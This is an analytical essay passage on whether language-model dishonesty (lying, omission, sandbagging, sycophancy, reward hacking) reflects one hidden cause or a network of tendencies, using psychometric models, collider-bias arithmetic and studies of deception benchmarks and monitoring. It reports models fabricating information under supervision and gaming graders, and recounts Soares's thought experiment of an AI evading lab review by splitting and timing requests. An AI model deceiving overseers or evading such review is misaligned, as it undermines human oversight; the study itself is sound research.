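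Shkolnikov's experiment shows how strongly a model's earlier output can affect its later output. Shkolnikov told two models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same transcript, so no run could contain a hidden choice that another lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. In another version, the model picked an option by random sampling, the usual way of selecting its next words, and that choice stayed in the transcript. The model's later preference matched the choice in about 99% of cases. The runs were identical until the random draw, so no earlier difference between them could have caused both the choice and the later preference.

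This is good evidence for the kind of link that network models require, but an honest model would also stick to its choice. To show that lies lead to more lies, a researcher could randomly assign a model's first answer to be true or false, then count the lies that follow.

Longer simulations come closer to this behaviour. In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 14 connected consulting tasks for a start-up. A second model supervised the work, and a third reviewed the full record for deception. The reviewer flagged 21% of interactions for Claude Sonnet 4, the lowest rate, and 79% for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, the highest. The researchers also describe "chains of deception", in which a model drifts from its instructions and, unless the supervisor corrects it, eventually makes up information. For example, after the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro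 to identify the documents it cited, the model began to claim that it had absorbed this requirement while still citing documents incorrectly.

A network model predicts these chains, but they are weaker evidence than Shkolnikov's result. They come from case studies, and the pressure to satisfy the supervisor lasted throughout each simulation, so it could have caused every step separately. A single deception state that switched on early and stayed on would also have produced a chain.

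During training, learning one kind of dishonesty might make another easier to learn. A model that cheats on coding tasks has to learn what its graders check. It could use what it learned to leave the incriminating parts out of its summaries. If the graders miss these omissions, cheating would be rewarded more often and the tendency to cheat would grow. Cheating and omission would then strengthen each other, as in the growth equation.

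Tendencies that grow together in this way need not share a mechanism afterwards. Van der Maas and colleagues note that people need short-term memory to learn a skill but may stop using it once the skill is automatic. Brain damage can therefore impair one ability and spare another that correlates highly with it in the population. Similarly, cheating and omission could correlate across language models even if they depended on separate directions within each trained model.

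The features inside a language model might also activate one another. In Anthropic's account of the leaked answer, features for avoiding suspicion were active after features for cheating, although nobody showed that one caused the other. While a standard language model computes each word fragment, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late feature can affect an early layer only through text that the model writes and then reads back. A feedback loop between early and late features would therefore have to pass through the transcript, where a monitor could see part of it.

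The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a direct link. Cramer and colleagues call one symptom's effect on another "direct" if it is real, and they expect it to involve many intermediate steps. For example, insomnia causes fatigue through the body's regulation of sleep. But suppose a lie in the transcript shifts the model into a dishonest persona, which leads it to tell a covering lie and might also make it sandbag and flatter the user. The first lie would have a real effect on later behaviour, but through a shared hidden state. A pure network model requires the links to run through different intermediate steps, and we cannot tell from a transcript alone whether they do.

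### Deception without a part that deceives

Nate Soares rejects a single deception mechanism for a different reason. In the essay "Deep Deceptiveness" (2023), he argues that deceptiveness is not a simple property of an AI's thoughts. In his view, an AI deceives its operators because doing so would in fact advance its goals, and because it is good at finding whatever advances them. Training it to avoid thoughts that look deceptive would leave its general problem-solving techniques in place, and these can combine to produce deception even if each one is harmless. Developers can't train those techniques away without crippling the AI.

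Soares illustrates this with a deliberately detailed story. An AI sends batches of experiments to a biology laboratory, where human operators review long requests before any work begins. Training has taught the AI to drop any thought of evading this review, but it can still notice that long and unfamiliar requests take longer. When its attempts to solve the problem keep stalling, it restates the problem as an abstract graph and searches the graph for a solution, a technique that has worked elsewhere. The solution is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen smaller requests first. The AI has avoided scrutiny without taking any step that a detector of deceptive thoughts would recognise.

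Soares says this exact story is unlikely, and it is a thought experiment rather than evidence about existing models. A reply, *Thoughts on solving deep deception*, points out that the AI in the story could understand that its operators were being misled but doesn't think about it. If it actively aimed not to deceive people, it could look for ways they were being misled and prevent them. The reply also accepts that developers cannot give an AI this goal just by steering it away from known kinds of deception.

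Soares's argument supports only part of the network view, because the parts it describes are useful general skills, not dishonest tendencies that strengthen one another. The argument could even explain a positive manifold by a common cause. If more capable models are better at finding every kind of deceptive shortcut, general ability would make their dishonest behaviours rise together. Measuring general ability would be of little use to a monitor, because it would be just as active during honest work. Hopkins and colleagues also found that larger models lied less in some settings, which suggests that ability is not the whole explanation.

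*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is closer to the idea of separate tendencies. It began as an account of how people's values form, but its proponents also apply it to AI systems. A shard is a set of learned computations that influences decisions in situations similar to those where rewards strengthened it. A child who has enjoyed juice, for instance, acquires a shard that pushes them towards juice when some is nearby. In a language model, one shard might push the model to agree when a user insists, and another might push it to cheat when a coding test is hard to pass.

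If shard theory is correct, sycophancy and cheating could have different triggers and internal causes. But the theory doesn't imply that they strengthen each other. Shards can also compete, which would correspond to negative interaction weights. If competition were common enough, some dishonest behaviours would correlate negatively and there would be no positive manifold.

### Are the interactions real?

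Critics of network theories object that supporters have mostly assumed that symptoms interact. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* notes that supporters justify causal links between symptoms partly because the links make sense, and that intuition may be a poor guide to causes. In *An agenda for symptom-based research*, a commentary on Cramer and colleagues, Fleeson, Furr and Arnold (2010) called for evidence that symptoms have causal power.

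Borsboom cites evidence that symptoms affect one another. When people record their moods repeatedly, one mood appears to influence another. Many pairs of symptoms also remain associated after researchers control for all the other symptoms, though Borsboom accepts that this evidence is indirect. Cramer and colleagues compared three statistical models of depression and anxiety symptoms, and the one with links between pairs of symptoms fitted best. But none of the three was a common-cause model, so the comparison doesn't show that a network explains the symptoms better than hidden disorders do.

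Mutualism can also fit a very wide range of results if researchers choose every interaction weight freely. With 16 abilities, it has 240 possible weights but only 120 correlations to fit, while a one-factor model has just 16 loadings. Van der Maas and colleagues admit that a model with freely chosen weights would not simplify the data, but they reply that experiments could fix some of the weights in advance, and that g is an assumption too. In their 2017 paper they add that a century of research has produced no agreement about what g is.

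Van der Maas and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g. A strong general factor in infancy, before the abilities had time to influence one another, would also count against it. For language models, the equivalent of the first test would be to find an internal state whose activity closely tracked a model's overall level of dishonesty. However, van der Maas and colleagues expect that a full explanation of intelligence may also need some common causes.

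A second commentary on Cramer and colleagues, also titled *Comorbidity* (2010), argues that networks of symptoms appear mainly in behaviour, whereas the core problem often lies in cognition or the brain. Similarly, when a language model lies and then covers up the lie, the transcript shows a chain of separate acts, but a single internal state could have produced them all. If so, the chain would be a poor guide to the mechanism, and researchers would have to look for the state in the activations.

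### What the view predicts for monitoring

If dishonest tendencies form a network, a detector trained on one should work on some others and fail on the rest. For example, a probe for lying might also catch omissions that cover up a lie, because the two occur in the same conversation, but miss sycophancy. Under a common-cause model, a detector that reads the shared state should do best on the behaviours with the highest loadings. Under mutualism, a lying detector could fail even on a behaviour that correlates strongly with lying across models, because the two might have strengthened each other during training but now use separate mechanisms.

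If early lies cause later ones, a monitor should also read the whole conversation, and catching the first lie would prevent more harm than catching the fifth. Xu and colleagues found that a reviewer with the full record identified 7.1% more deception than one that saw only the step after each event. Some of the extra cases were omissions or false statements several turns later. The gain is modest, and a reviewer that has already seen one lie may judge later statements more harshly.

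A sharper prediction is hysteresis, meaning that the lying continues after its original cause is gone. Suppose a model starts lying when a prompt threatens it with deletion, and the user then withdraws the threat. The lies would stop if they came from a deception state that depended only on the threat. But tendencies that strongly reinforced one another would keep the model lying, because the earlier lies would still be in the transcript and would still need covering up. Replacing those lies with true answers should then make the model honest again. If training had formed the links between the tendencies instead, editing the transcript would have much less effect.

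Developers might also benefit more from watching bridge behaviours, which link other behaviours together, than from watching the most harmful ones. A false report about effort, for instance, could connect sandbagging on a test with faking the results of a coding task. But developers could not identify a bridge from its loading alone, and the best place to intervene may not be obvious. Van der Maas and colleagues mention that biologists sometimes clear a murky lake by removing most of its fish, which can work better than reducing the fertiliser that probably made the water murky.

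## Why correlations alone cannot tell the two structures apart

In the mutualism example, a one-factor model perfectly fitted the correlations among three tendencies that strengthened one another. Different mechanisms can also match in more than their correlations. *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) proves that when each behaviour is either present or absent, a network, a common cause and selective observation of cases can all produce exactly the same probability distribution over combinations of behaviours. *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2018) gives the mathematics in more detail. Testing more language models would not help to choose between mechanisms that produce the same distribution.

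### Three behaviours that push one another

Physicists devised the *Ising model* to explain magnetism. Each particle in a piece of iron points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours, so the whole piece can become a magnet even though no particle responds to the piece as a whole. The same equation can describe a network of yes-or-no behaviours:

p(x) ∝ exp(Σ μᵢxᵢ + Σ σᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

Here xᵢ is +1 if a language model shows behaviour i and −1 if it doesn't, and x is a whole pattern, such as lying and omitting without sandbagging. μᵢ (mu) is the behaviour's own tendency to occur. σᵢⱼ (sigma) is the strength of the link between behaviours i and j, and the second sum covers every pair. A positive link makes patterns in which both behaviours occur, or neither does, more likely. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we divide each pattern's value by the total for all patterns to get its probability.

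In the *Curie–Weiss model*, a special case of the Ising model, every pair has the same link strength σ. The links' contribution then depends only on s, the sum of the xᵢ, because s² equals the number of behaviours plus twice the sum of the products xᵢxⱼ. We can therefore write the second part of the equation as exp(σs²/2), apart from a constant that cancels in the division.

Take lying, omission and sandbagging, set every μᵢ to zero and make each link 0.5. Then p(x) is proportional to exp(0.25s²):

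| Behaviours present | s | Number of patterns | exp(0.25s²) | Probability of each pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 1 | 9.488 | 0.356 |
| Two | 1 | 3 | 1.284 | 0.048 |
| One | −1 | 3 | 1.284 | 0.048 |
| None | −3 | 1 | 9.488 | 0.356 |

The values for the eight patterns add up to 26.68. All three behaviours agree (all present or all absent) with probability 2 × 9.488 ÷ 26.68 = 0.711, compared with 0.25 if there were no links. In a mixed pattern, two of the three pairs disagree, so any particular pair disagrees with probability 0.1925 and agrees with probability 0.8075. Because each behaviour occurs half the time, the correlation between any two is 0.8075 − 0.1925 = 0.615.

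A language model that lies and omits information has an 88% chance of also sandbagging, while one that does neither has a 12% chance. If the network is the true mechanism, the chances differ because lying and omission each make the model more likely to sandbag.

### Turning the links into a hidden variable

The *Rasch model*, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 for scoring tests, is a common-cause model for the same kind of data. Each pupil has an ability θ (theta), and each question has a difficulty δᵢ (delta). With right and wrong answers coded as +1 and −1, the probability of a right answer is:

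P(xᵢ = +1 | θ) = exp(θ − δᵢ) / [exp(θ − δᵢ) + exp(δᵢ − θ)]

For dishonesty, θ would be the level of a deception variable and δᵢ would be how hard it is to bring out behaviour i. If every δᵢ is zero, a language model shows each behaviour with probability 0.88 when θ = 1 and 0.5 when θ = 0. The behaviours are independent once we fix θ.

The mathematician Mark Kac found the step that connects this model to the Curie–Weiss model. It starts by expanding a square:

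−(θ − σs)²/2σ = −θ²/2σ + sθ − σs²/2

Next, take the exponential of both sides and integrate over θ. The left side becomes the area under a bell curve with its centre at σs. Moving the centre doesn't change the area, which is always √(2πσ). Rearranging gives *Kac's identity*:

exp(σs²/2) = (1/√(2πσ)) ∫ exp(sθ − θ²/2σ) dθ

The square on the left links the behaviours, because s² contains products such as x₁x₂. On the right, s appears only in sθ, which is x₁θ + x₂θ + x₃θ. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so exp(sθ) splits into exp(x₁θ) × exp(x₂θ) × exp(x₃θ). Each behaviour has its own factor, and the factors share only θ.

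These factors are not yet probabilities. To make them so, we divide each one by e^θ + e^−θ, which is its total over the two possible values of xᵢ. We then multiply the rest of the expression by (e^θ + e^−θ)³ to compensate. With σ = 0.5, the result is:

p(x) = ∫ g(θ) × Πᵢ [exp(xᵢθ) / (e^θ + e^−θ)] dθ

g(θ) = exp(−θ²) (e^θ + e^−θ)³ / 47.29

Π multiplies the three terms together, and each term is the Rasch model with zero difficulty. g is the distribution of θ across language models. Dividing by 47.29, which is 26.68 × √π, makes the area under g equal to 1.

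This common-cause model gives the same table. The factors of e^θ + e^−θ cancel, which leaves the integral of exp(sθ − θ²) divided by 47.29. By Kac's identity, that integral is √π × exp(0.25s²). The probability is therefore 1.772 × 9.488 ÷ 47.29 = 0.356 for s = 3 and 1.772 × 1.284 ÷ 47.29 = 0.048 for s = 1.

The distribution g has two peaks, near θ = −1.29 and θ = 1.29, so a researcher who fitted this model might report that language models fall into an honest group and a deceptive group. Weaker links would give a single peak. Marsman and colleagues simulated networks of 20 behaviours and found that a Rasch model with a normal, single-peaked distribution of θ fitted well when the links were weak but not when they were strong. A mixture of two normal distributions fitted much better. A poor fit may therefore mean only that the researcher assumed the wrong distribution for θ.

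A researcher could construct a variable this precise after the behaviours had occurred, so it need not have existed beforehand. Given a pattern with sum s, θ in this example follows a normal distribution with mean 0.5s and variance 0.5. The researcher could therefore record each model's behaviours, halve s and add normal noise with mean zero and variance 0.5. The resulting number has the distribution g, and the behaviours are independent among models that share the same value of it. It satisfies every statistical requirement for a common cause, even though it was computed from the behaviours and so could not have caused them.

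Most networks have links of different strengths, and they may need more than one hidden variable. A standard matrix calculation rewrites the links as several squared sums, each with its own weights, and Kac's identity then turns each square into a separate variable. The weights are not unique, and Marsman and colleagues show two very different sets that give the same probabilities for the behaviours. A researcher should therefore be cautious about naming a hidden variable after the behaviours with the largest weights.

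### Correlations from selection alone

Behaviours that have no common cause and don't influence one another can also be correlated if researchers see only cases that share a *common effect* of those behaviours. For instance, Marsman and colleagues note that if a person diagnosed with depression lacks one symptom, the others become more likely, because something must have led to the diagnosis.

The way models are selected can reproduce the three-behaviour table exactly. In a hypothetical set of 8,000 language models, lying, omission and sandbagging are independent and each occurs in half the models. About 2,000 models are consistent, showing all three behaviours or none, and about 6,000 are mixed. A team that wants clear examples for training a detector keeps all the consistent models but only 13.5% of the mixed ones. Its collection then has 2,000 consistent models (71.1%) and about 812 mixed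 ones, and each pair of behaviours correlates at 0.615.

In general, Kruis and Maris make the probability of keeping a case proportional to exp(σs²/2). Here, that probability is 1 for consistent models and exp(−2), or 0.135, for mixed ones. The team's collection would appear to contain a deception variable because the team had discarded most of the mixed models, which are the evidence against one.

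### What release decisions do to correlations

Outside researchers mostly study models that a developer chose to release, and safety tests influence that choice. The effect on the correlations depends on how the developer weighs the results. Suppose that lying and sandbagging are independent across 400 candidate models, with 100 models showing neither, 100 only lying, 100 only sandbagging and 100 both. Three release policies give different results:

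| Release policy | Neither | Only lying | Only sandbagging | Both | Correlation after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined standard: one fault is acceptable, two are not | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Separate penalties: each fault halves the chance of release | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| No faults allowed, but a random tenth of models skip the tests | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.41 |

Under the combined standard, a released model that lies does not sandbag, because a model that did both would have failed. If some models are released without being tested, a released model that lies is probably one of them, so it is more likely than other released models to sandbag too.

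One rule covers all three policies. It uses four chances of release: q₀₀ for models with neither fault, q₁₀ and q₀₁ for models with only one fault, and q₁₁ for models with both. Selection makes the association between the faults more positive if q₁₁ × q₀₀ is greater than q₁₀ × q₀₁, and more negative if it is smaller. Researchers can measure this association by multiplying the number of models with both faults by the number with neither, then dividing by the product of the two single-fault counts. Release multiplies each count by its own q, so it multiplies the whole measure by (q₁₁ × q₀₀) / (q₁₀ × q₀₁).

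Epidemiologists call this effect collider bias. *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (Gkatzionis and Seaman, 2023) shows that the same comparison also determines the size of the bias in linear regression, used for continuous measurements, and Poisson regression, used for counts. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) gives a medical example in which two ways of sampling patients from the same population bias the association between diabetes and gallbladder inflammation in opposite directions.

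Developers may also use continuous scores and release a model when its total safety is high enough. If two scores have equal variance, their correlation is:

r = (variance of total − variance of difference) / (variance of total + variance of difference)

A cutoff on the total narrows the range of totals. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the cutoff leaves the spread of the differences between them unchanged, so their correlation must fall. Suppose the scores correlate at 0.5, as in the mutualism example, and the developer releases the safer half of its models. The variance of the total falls from 3 to 1.09 while the variance of the difference stays at 1, and the correlation drops to 0.04. If the scores had been independent before selection, their correlation among the released models would be −0.47. *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score* describes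 the same pattern in Ising networks, where choosing cases by a minimum total weakens positive links and can turn weak or absent ones negative.

A correlation near zero among released models is therefore poor evidence against a deception variable. If we know that the developers use a cutoff on total safety, a positive correlation is more informative, because that cutoff could not have created it. A developer could measure the distortion directly by running the same tests on the models it decided not to release.

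### One factor against a sparse network

The equivalence holds between flexible models. Psychologists usually test narrower ones, such as a single factor or a *sparse network*, in which many pairs of variables have no direct link. These narrower models can make conflicting predictions.

The predictions concern *partial correlations*, which measure how closely two behaviours go together when a third is held constant. In the earlier one-factor example, lying, omission and sandbagging had loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so lying and sandbagging correlated at 0.63. Holding omission constant gives:

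(0.63 − 0.72 × 0.56) / √[(1 − 0.72²)(1 − 0.56²)] = 0.39

The correlation shrinks but doesn't vanish, because omission is an imperfect measure of the hidden variable. *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (Waldorp and Marsman, 2020) proves that a single factor always produces a network with a link between every pair of variables. *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (2018) adds that each partial correlation must lie between zero and the ordinary correlation.

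Suppose instead that lying leads to omission and omission leads to sandbagging, with no other links. If the two linked pairs still correlate at 0.72 and 0.56, lying and sandbagging should correlate at only 0.72 × 0.56 = 0.40, and holding omission constant should reduce that correlation to zero. Real data could rule out either the single factor or the chain.

A supporter of hidden causes could reply by adding another factor. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) shows that a chain of three yes-or-no variables matches a model with two hidden traits. One trait raises all three variables, while the other raises the first and lowers the last. The traits have exactly opposite effects on the association between the first and last variables, so no direct link appears between them. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* (2021) argues that equivalent models need not be equally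 plausible, because a simple assumption in one can become a constraint with no clear meaning in the other. Here, it would be unremarkable for two behaviours to have no direct effect on each other, but the hidden-cause model needs two real causes to cancel exactly, which would be a strange coincidence.

This argument helps only when links are missing, and none are missing in the mutualism example.

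### Does a better fit favour the network?

Research on intelligence has gone furthest in comparing the two kinds of model. *Extending psychometric network analysis* (Kan, van der Maas and Levine, 2019) compared a network with a model in which g influences four narrower abilities, such as verbal comprehension and working memory. The data came from 1,800 people who took the 15 parts of a standard adult intelligence test. The network had the better (lower) BIC, a score that penalises models for each extra adjustable number, at 610 compared with 1,177 for the g model.

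The network had about 30 more adjustable parameters than the g model, and Kan and colleagues had chosen its links using the same data. To check whether this flexibility explained the result, they simulated data from each model. When the data came from the g model, that model had the better BIC in 99.8% of runs, so the method does not automatically favour networks. They also split a sample of 301 schoolchildren at random, built a network from one half and tested it on the other. The network still fitted the second half better than the g model did, though less well than it fitted the first.

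Other researchers questioned, in *The Effects of Using Partial or Uncorrected Correlation Matrices*, whether the networks and factor models in these comparisons had been fitted to the same correlations. Kan, de Jonge and colleagues (2020) replied in *How to Compare Psychometric Factor and Network Models* that the models had been, and ran a harder test by fitting the pattern of links from the American sample to data from 1,112 people in Hungary. On a measure of misfit for which values up to 0.05 count as good, the network scored 0.037 and the g model 0.056. A more flexible model, with a general factor alongside separate group factors, scored 0.048.

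*Investigating the Structure of Intelligence Using Latent Variable and Psychometric Network Modeling* objects to comparing a factor model specified in advance with a network found by exploring the data. The Hungarian result also partly addresses this objection, because the pattern of links was fixed before the test, although their strengths were not.

These studies are good evidence against one particular g model, but much weaker evidence that mental abilities influence one another. The links in the networks are partial correlations, which can arise even if neither ability influences the other. In a third dataset, immediate and delayed recall had a partial correlation of 0.73 among younger adults. Better immediate recall might improve delayed recall, but the correlation could also arise because both tests measure memory for words.

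Kan and colleagues also built a mutualism model that predicts exactly the same correlations among Spearman's six school subjects as a one-factor model does, so a good fit for g would not have counted against mutualism either. In that model, the interaction weight is 0.28 between classics and French and 0.07 between pitch and music. Kan and colleagues conclude that their results favour mutualism over a single g, but they do not rule out common influences such as genes or schooling.

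The evidence would be weaker still for language models. Van Bork and colleagues warn that psychologists studying general factors often compare statistical models that are almost indistinguishable, so small chance differences in the sample can lead to very different theories. Kan and colleagues had data from 1,800 people, whereas the questionnaire study by Plisiecki and colleagues covered 50 language models. Many language models also share training data or descend from the same earlier model, so 50 of them provide less independent evidence than 50 people would.

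### Observing honesty and imposing it

The three mechanisms can still predict different results when researchers change a behaviour instead of just recording it. In the three-behaviour example, 50% of all language models omit important facts, but only 19% of those that don't lie omit them. The network, the common cause and selection all predict this difference in recorded behaviour.

Suppose a developer now forces every model to answer truthfully, for example with a filter that replaces each lie. If the behaviours form a network, lying makes omission more likely, so removing the lies lowers the omission rate from 50% to 19%. If both behaviours come from θ, the filter does not change θ and the rate stays at 50%. The rate also stays at 50% if selection produced the correlation and the developer adds the filter afterwards.

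Marsman and colleagues point out that this test works only if behaviours cannot affect the hidden variable. If lies in the transcript can change a model's persona, the filter could reduce omissions even if lies and omissions share a common cause. A change that acts on several behaviours at once needs a different test, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's proportionality test.

Repeated measurements can also help. Kan and colleagues acknowledge that their data came from a single point in each person's life and recommend following people over time to see whether a high level of one ability leads to faster growth in another. Researchers could similarly test copies of a language model saved at different stages of training to see whether more lying at one stage is followed by a larger rise in sandbagging by the next.

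## Whether dishonest behaviours go together in people and in language models

Common-cause and network models both explain correlations between dishonest behaviours, so they are relevant only if those correlations exist. Psychologists looked for them in children a century ago and found much weaker correlations than Spearman had found between performance in different school subjects.

### Honesty in schoolchildren

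In the 1920s, Hartshorne and May tested whether schoolchildren would cheat, lie and steal when they had the chance. *Studies in Deceit* (1928) reported that children who were dishonest in one situation were often honest in another, even when the situations were quite similar. Honesty in any two situations correlated at only about 0.20. The philosopher John Doris (2002), in *Character and Consistency*, quotes Hartshorne and May's conclusion that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation".

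This correlation is weak. If half of the children cheated on a test and half kept a coin that wasn't theirs, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that 60% of the cheats kept the coin, compared with 40% of the other children. A teacher who knew who had cheated could correctly predict whether a child kept the coin 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

However, Burton (1963), in *Generality of honesty reconsidered*, reanalysed the data and argued that honesty had some generality after all. Simple arithmetic shows how this could be true. In the common-cause model, a correlation of 0.20 between every pair of tests gives each test a loading of √0.20, or 0.45. A general tendency towards honesty would then explain 20% of the variation in each test, leaving 80% to the situation, chance and everything else. But much of that 80% cancels out when researchers average several tests. The average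 of ten such tests would correlate with the average of another ten at:

10 × 0.20 / (1 + 9 × 0.20) = 0.71

So it could be hard to predict what a child will do next, yet quite easy to tell which children are more honest overall.

Doris calls a trait *stable* if a person shows it repeatedly in similar situations, and *consistent* if they show it across very different ones. He denies that broad traits such as honesty are consistent, but accepts that people have narrow "local" traits. A language model with a local trait might lie whenever a prompt threatens it with deletion but answer customers truthfully, so a developer who tested it only on customer questions would not discover the lies.

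Doris's position belongs to a movement called situationism. Very few psychologists today would accept the claims that situationists made in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016). Some personality researchers now argue that all harmful traits share a common core, the Dark Factor. Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues found that this factor shares about 66% of its variance with low scores on Honesty-Humility, a standard personality dimension. That is far more unity than Hartshorne and May found, but personality scales usually record how people describe themselves, and Doris points out that such descriptions often correlate weakly or not at all with behaviour.

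### A general factor across 24 models

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) is the closest equivalent for language models. It tested 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviours, using 904 scenarios. In one scenario, a user wants help with an investor pitch for a business that spends $150 to win each customer and gets about $60 back. If the model objects, the user replies that Uber also lost money for years, and then mentions having raised $2 million before. The model scores well if it maintains its criticism and poorly if it gives in. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every conversation from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

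The models' average scores ranged from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. Of the correlations between behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and the average was 0.540. The first principal component accounted for 60.2% of the variation, compared with 7.8% for the second. Petrova and Burden call it a general alignment factor and compare it to *g*. These are some of its loadings:

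| Behaviour tested | Loading |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 0.963 |
| Deception | 0.955 |
| Long-horizon sabotage | 0.928 |
| Privacy | 0.927 |
| Sycophancy | 0.885 |
| Reward hacking | 0.859 |
| Scheming | 0.777 |
| Lying by omission | 0.689 |
| Sandbagging | 0.232 |
| Self-preservation | −0.113 |

The factor looks more like a general disposition to behave well, the broadest of the three candidates for the hidden variable, than a deception variable. A deception variable should affect deceptive behaviours more than others. Strategic deception does have one of the highest loadings, but privacy has a higher loading than sycophancy or lying by omission. The average loading is 0.690 for behaviours in the honesty category and 0.770 for those in the safety category, such as refusing to produce harmful content.

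Some of the high correlations may also come from overlapping tests. "Deception" and "strategic deception" correlated at 0.932, and the two tests are similar. The first tests whether a model refuses to take part in deception, and the second tests whether it avoids deceiving for advantage. Like Spearman's two Latin exercises, they might correlate closely regardless of how the other tests are related.

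The low loading for sandbagging is hard to interpret because nearly every model scored close to 5, which left little variation for the factor to explain. In the tests by Hopkins and colleagues, however, every model lied in most of the sandbagging scenarios. The two sets of scenarios evidently put models under different kinds of pressure, so neither result is representative of sandbagging in general.

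The negative loading for self-preservation is too small to show a relationship in either direction, because with 24 models, chance alone often produces correlations between −0.4 and 0.4. Petrova and Burden take it to mean that better-behaved models are less inclined to preserve themselves, but their scoring guide suggests the opposite. In the guide's example, a model earns a 5 by supporting a switch that would shut it down, so a negative loading would mean that models that behaved better elsewhere were slightly less willing to accept such controls.

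### Other explanations for the general factor

Petrova and Burden acknowledge that having fewer models than behaviours rules out some standard checks and could make the factor unstable, but they note that several indicators agree. These include the large first component, the mostly positive correlations and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978 out of a maximum of 1. Alpha measures how consistently a set of scores ranks the models.

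These indicators agree largely because they all depend on the average correlation. With 37 behaviours and an average correlation of 0.540, the first component must account for at least (1 + 36 × 0.540) / 37, or 55%, of the variation. The same two numbers give an alpha of 0.98. Alpha would still be 0.90 if the average correlation were only 0.20, as it was for the children. A comparison with random data is more informative, because the largest component there rarely exceeded 14% of the variation, which makes chance a poor explanation for the observed 60.2%.

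The models' average correlation of 0.540 also looks much higher than the children's 0.20, but the two figures are not comparable. Each of the models' scores averages about 24 scenarios. If every pair of scenarios correlated at just 0.05 across models, two such averages would correlate at:

24 × 0.05 / (1 + 23 × 0.05) = 0.56

By the same formula, averages of 24 tests that each correlated at 0.20 would correlate at 0.86. Dishonesty could therefore be less unified in language models than in children, despite the higher figure. Scenarios that test the same behaviour probably correlate more strongly than this example assumes, which would mean that scenarios testing different behaviours also correlate at more than 0.05. Petrova and Burden have released the score for every scenario, so other researchers can calculate the actual correlations.

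Differences between developers could also produce a general factor. Suppose half of the models come from companies that spend heavily on safety training, and these models score two standard deviations higher on every behaviour. Even if the behaviours were unrelated within each half, any two would correlate at 0.5 across all the models. The common cause would be the companies' spending, which no probe could find in a model's activations. Petrova and Burden found a gap of this kind, with closed models averaging 4.05 and open ones 3.41. They accept that the factor might exist because developers apply similar training to many behaviours.

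Models from the same developer are not independent evidence either, although some differ more than others. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly identical profiles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite were clearly different. Petrova and Burden's 24 models therefore probably provide less evidence than 24 unrelated models would, but more than a single model from each of the nine developers would. Developers also chose to release all 24, and this selection can strengthen or weaken correlations.

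Another concern is that one AI judge scored everything. If the judge gave higher scores to a certain style of answer, models that wrote in that style would score higher on all 37 behaviours. Petrova and Burden found that the judge's scores for 50 conversations correlated at 0.84 with the average scores of human raters, and that its scores on a larger set correlated at 0.77 with GPT-5.2's and 0.72 with Gemini 3 Pro's. They also found almost no bias towards other Claude models. But the judge and the human raters often disagreed about which failures had occurred, with an agreement score of 0.11 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Similar overall scores may therefore reflect a general impression of an answer more than the specific behaviour under test.

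AI judges could also share a bias that comparing them with one another would not reveal. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked people and AI judges how far models padded their answers. The AI judges' ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Researchers could have different people score different behaviours to find out whether a rater's overall impression inflated the correlations between behaviours.

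Capability explains part of the factor. Across 19 of the models, it correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, so the two share about 52% of their variance. Suppose that two behaviours each correlate at 0.54 with capability and at 0.54 with each other, which is roughly typical if capability relates to behaviour only through the factor. Holding capability constant would reduce their correlation to:

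(0.54 − 0.54²) / (1 − 0.54²) = 0.35

Something else must explain the substantial correlation that remains. The more capable models also behaved better. If general problem-solving ability were the main source of deception, as Soares's argument might suggest, they should have behaved worse. But newer and more capable models may also have had more safety training, and they may be better at recognising what a test is measuring.

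None of these explanations rules out a real variable behind the factor. But a principal component only summarises the scores, and a network of linked tendencies could produce the same correlations. Fine-tuning one model on a single behaviour and retesting it on the others would distinguish these possibilities better than comparing more models.

### What models report about themselves

Asking models to describe themselves is easier than observing them under pressure, but the large general factors it produces can be misleading. In the questionnaire study by Plisiecki and colleagues, the shared component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores. It correlated strongly, in absolute value, with both a mindfulness questionnaire (0.938) and one meant to catch people who describe themselves too favourably (0.910), although the two were designed to measure different things.

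The component reflected social desirability as well as a readiness to claim feelings and bodily experiences. Plisiecki and colleagues had people rate the content of 289 questionnaire items, and found that models with high scores on the component agreed less readily with socially desirable statements. This association was stronger than the one with inner experience. But together, the six rated properties explained only 22.1% of the differences in how closely items tracked the component, so most of its meaning remains unclear.

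Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the component comes from training models to be agreeable without presenting themselves as human. They also give a reason to doubt that companies aim for this result, which is that two models from the same company scored very differently. On a scale that ran from about −10 to 8, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34.

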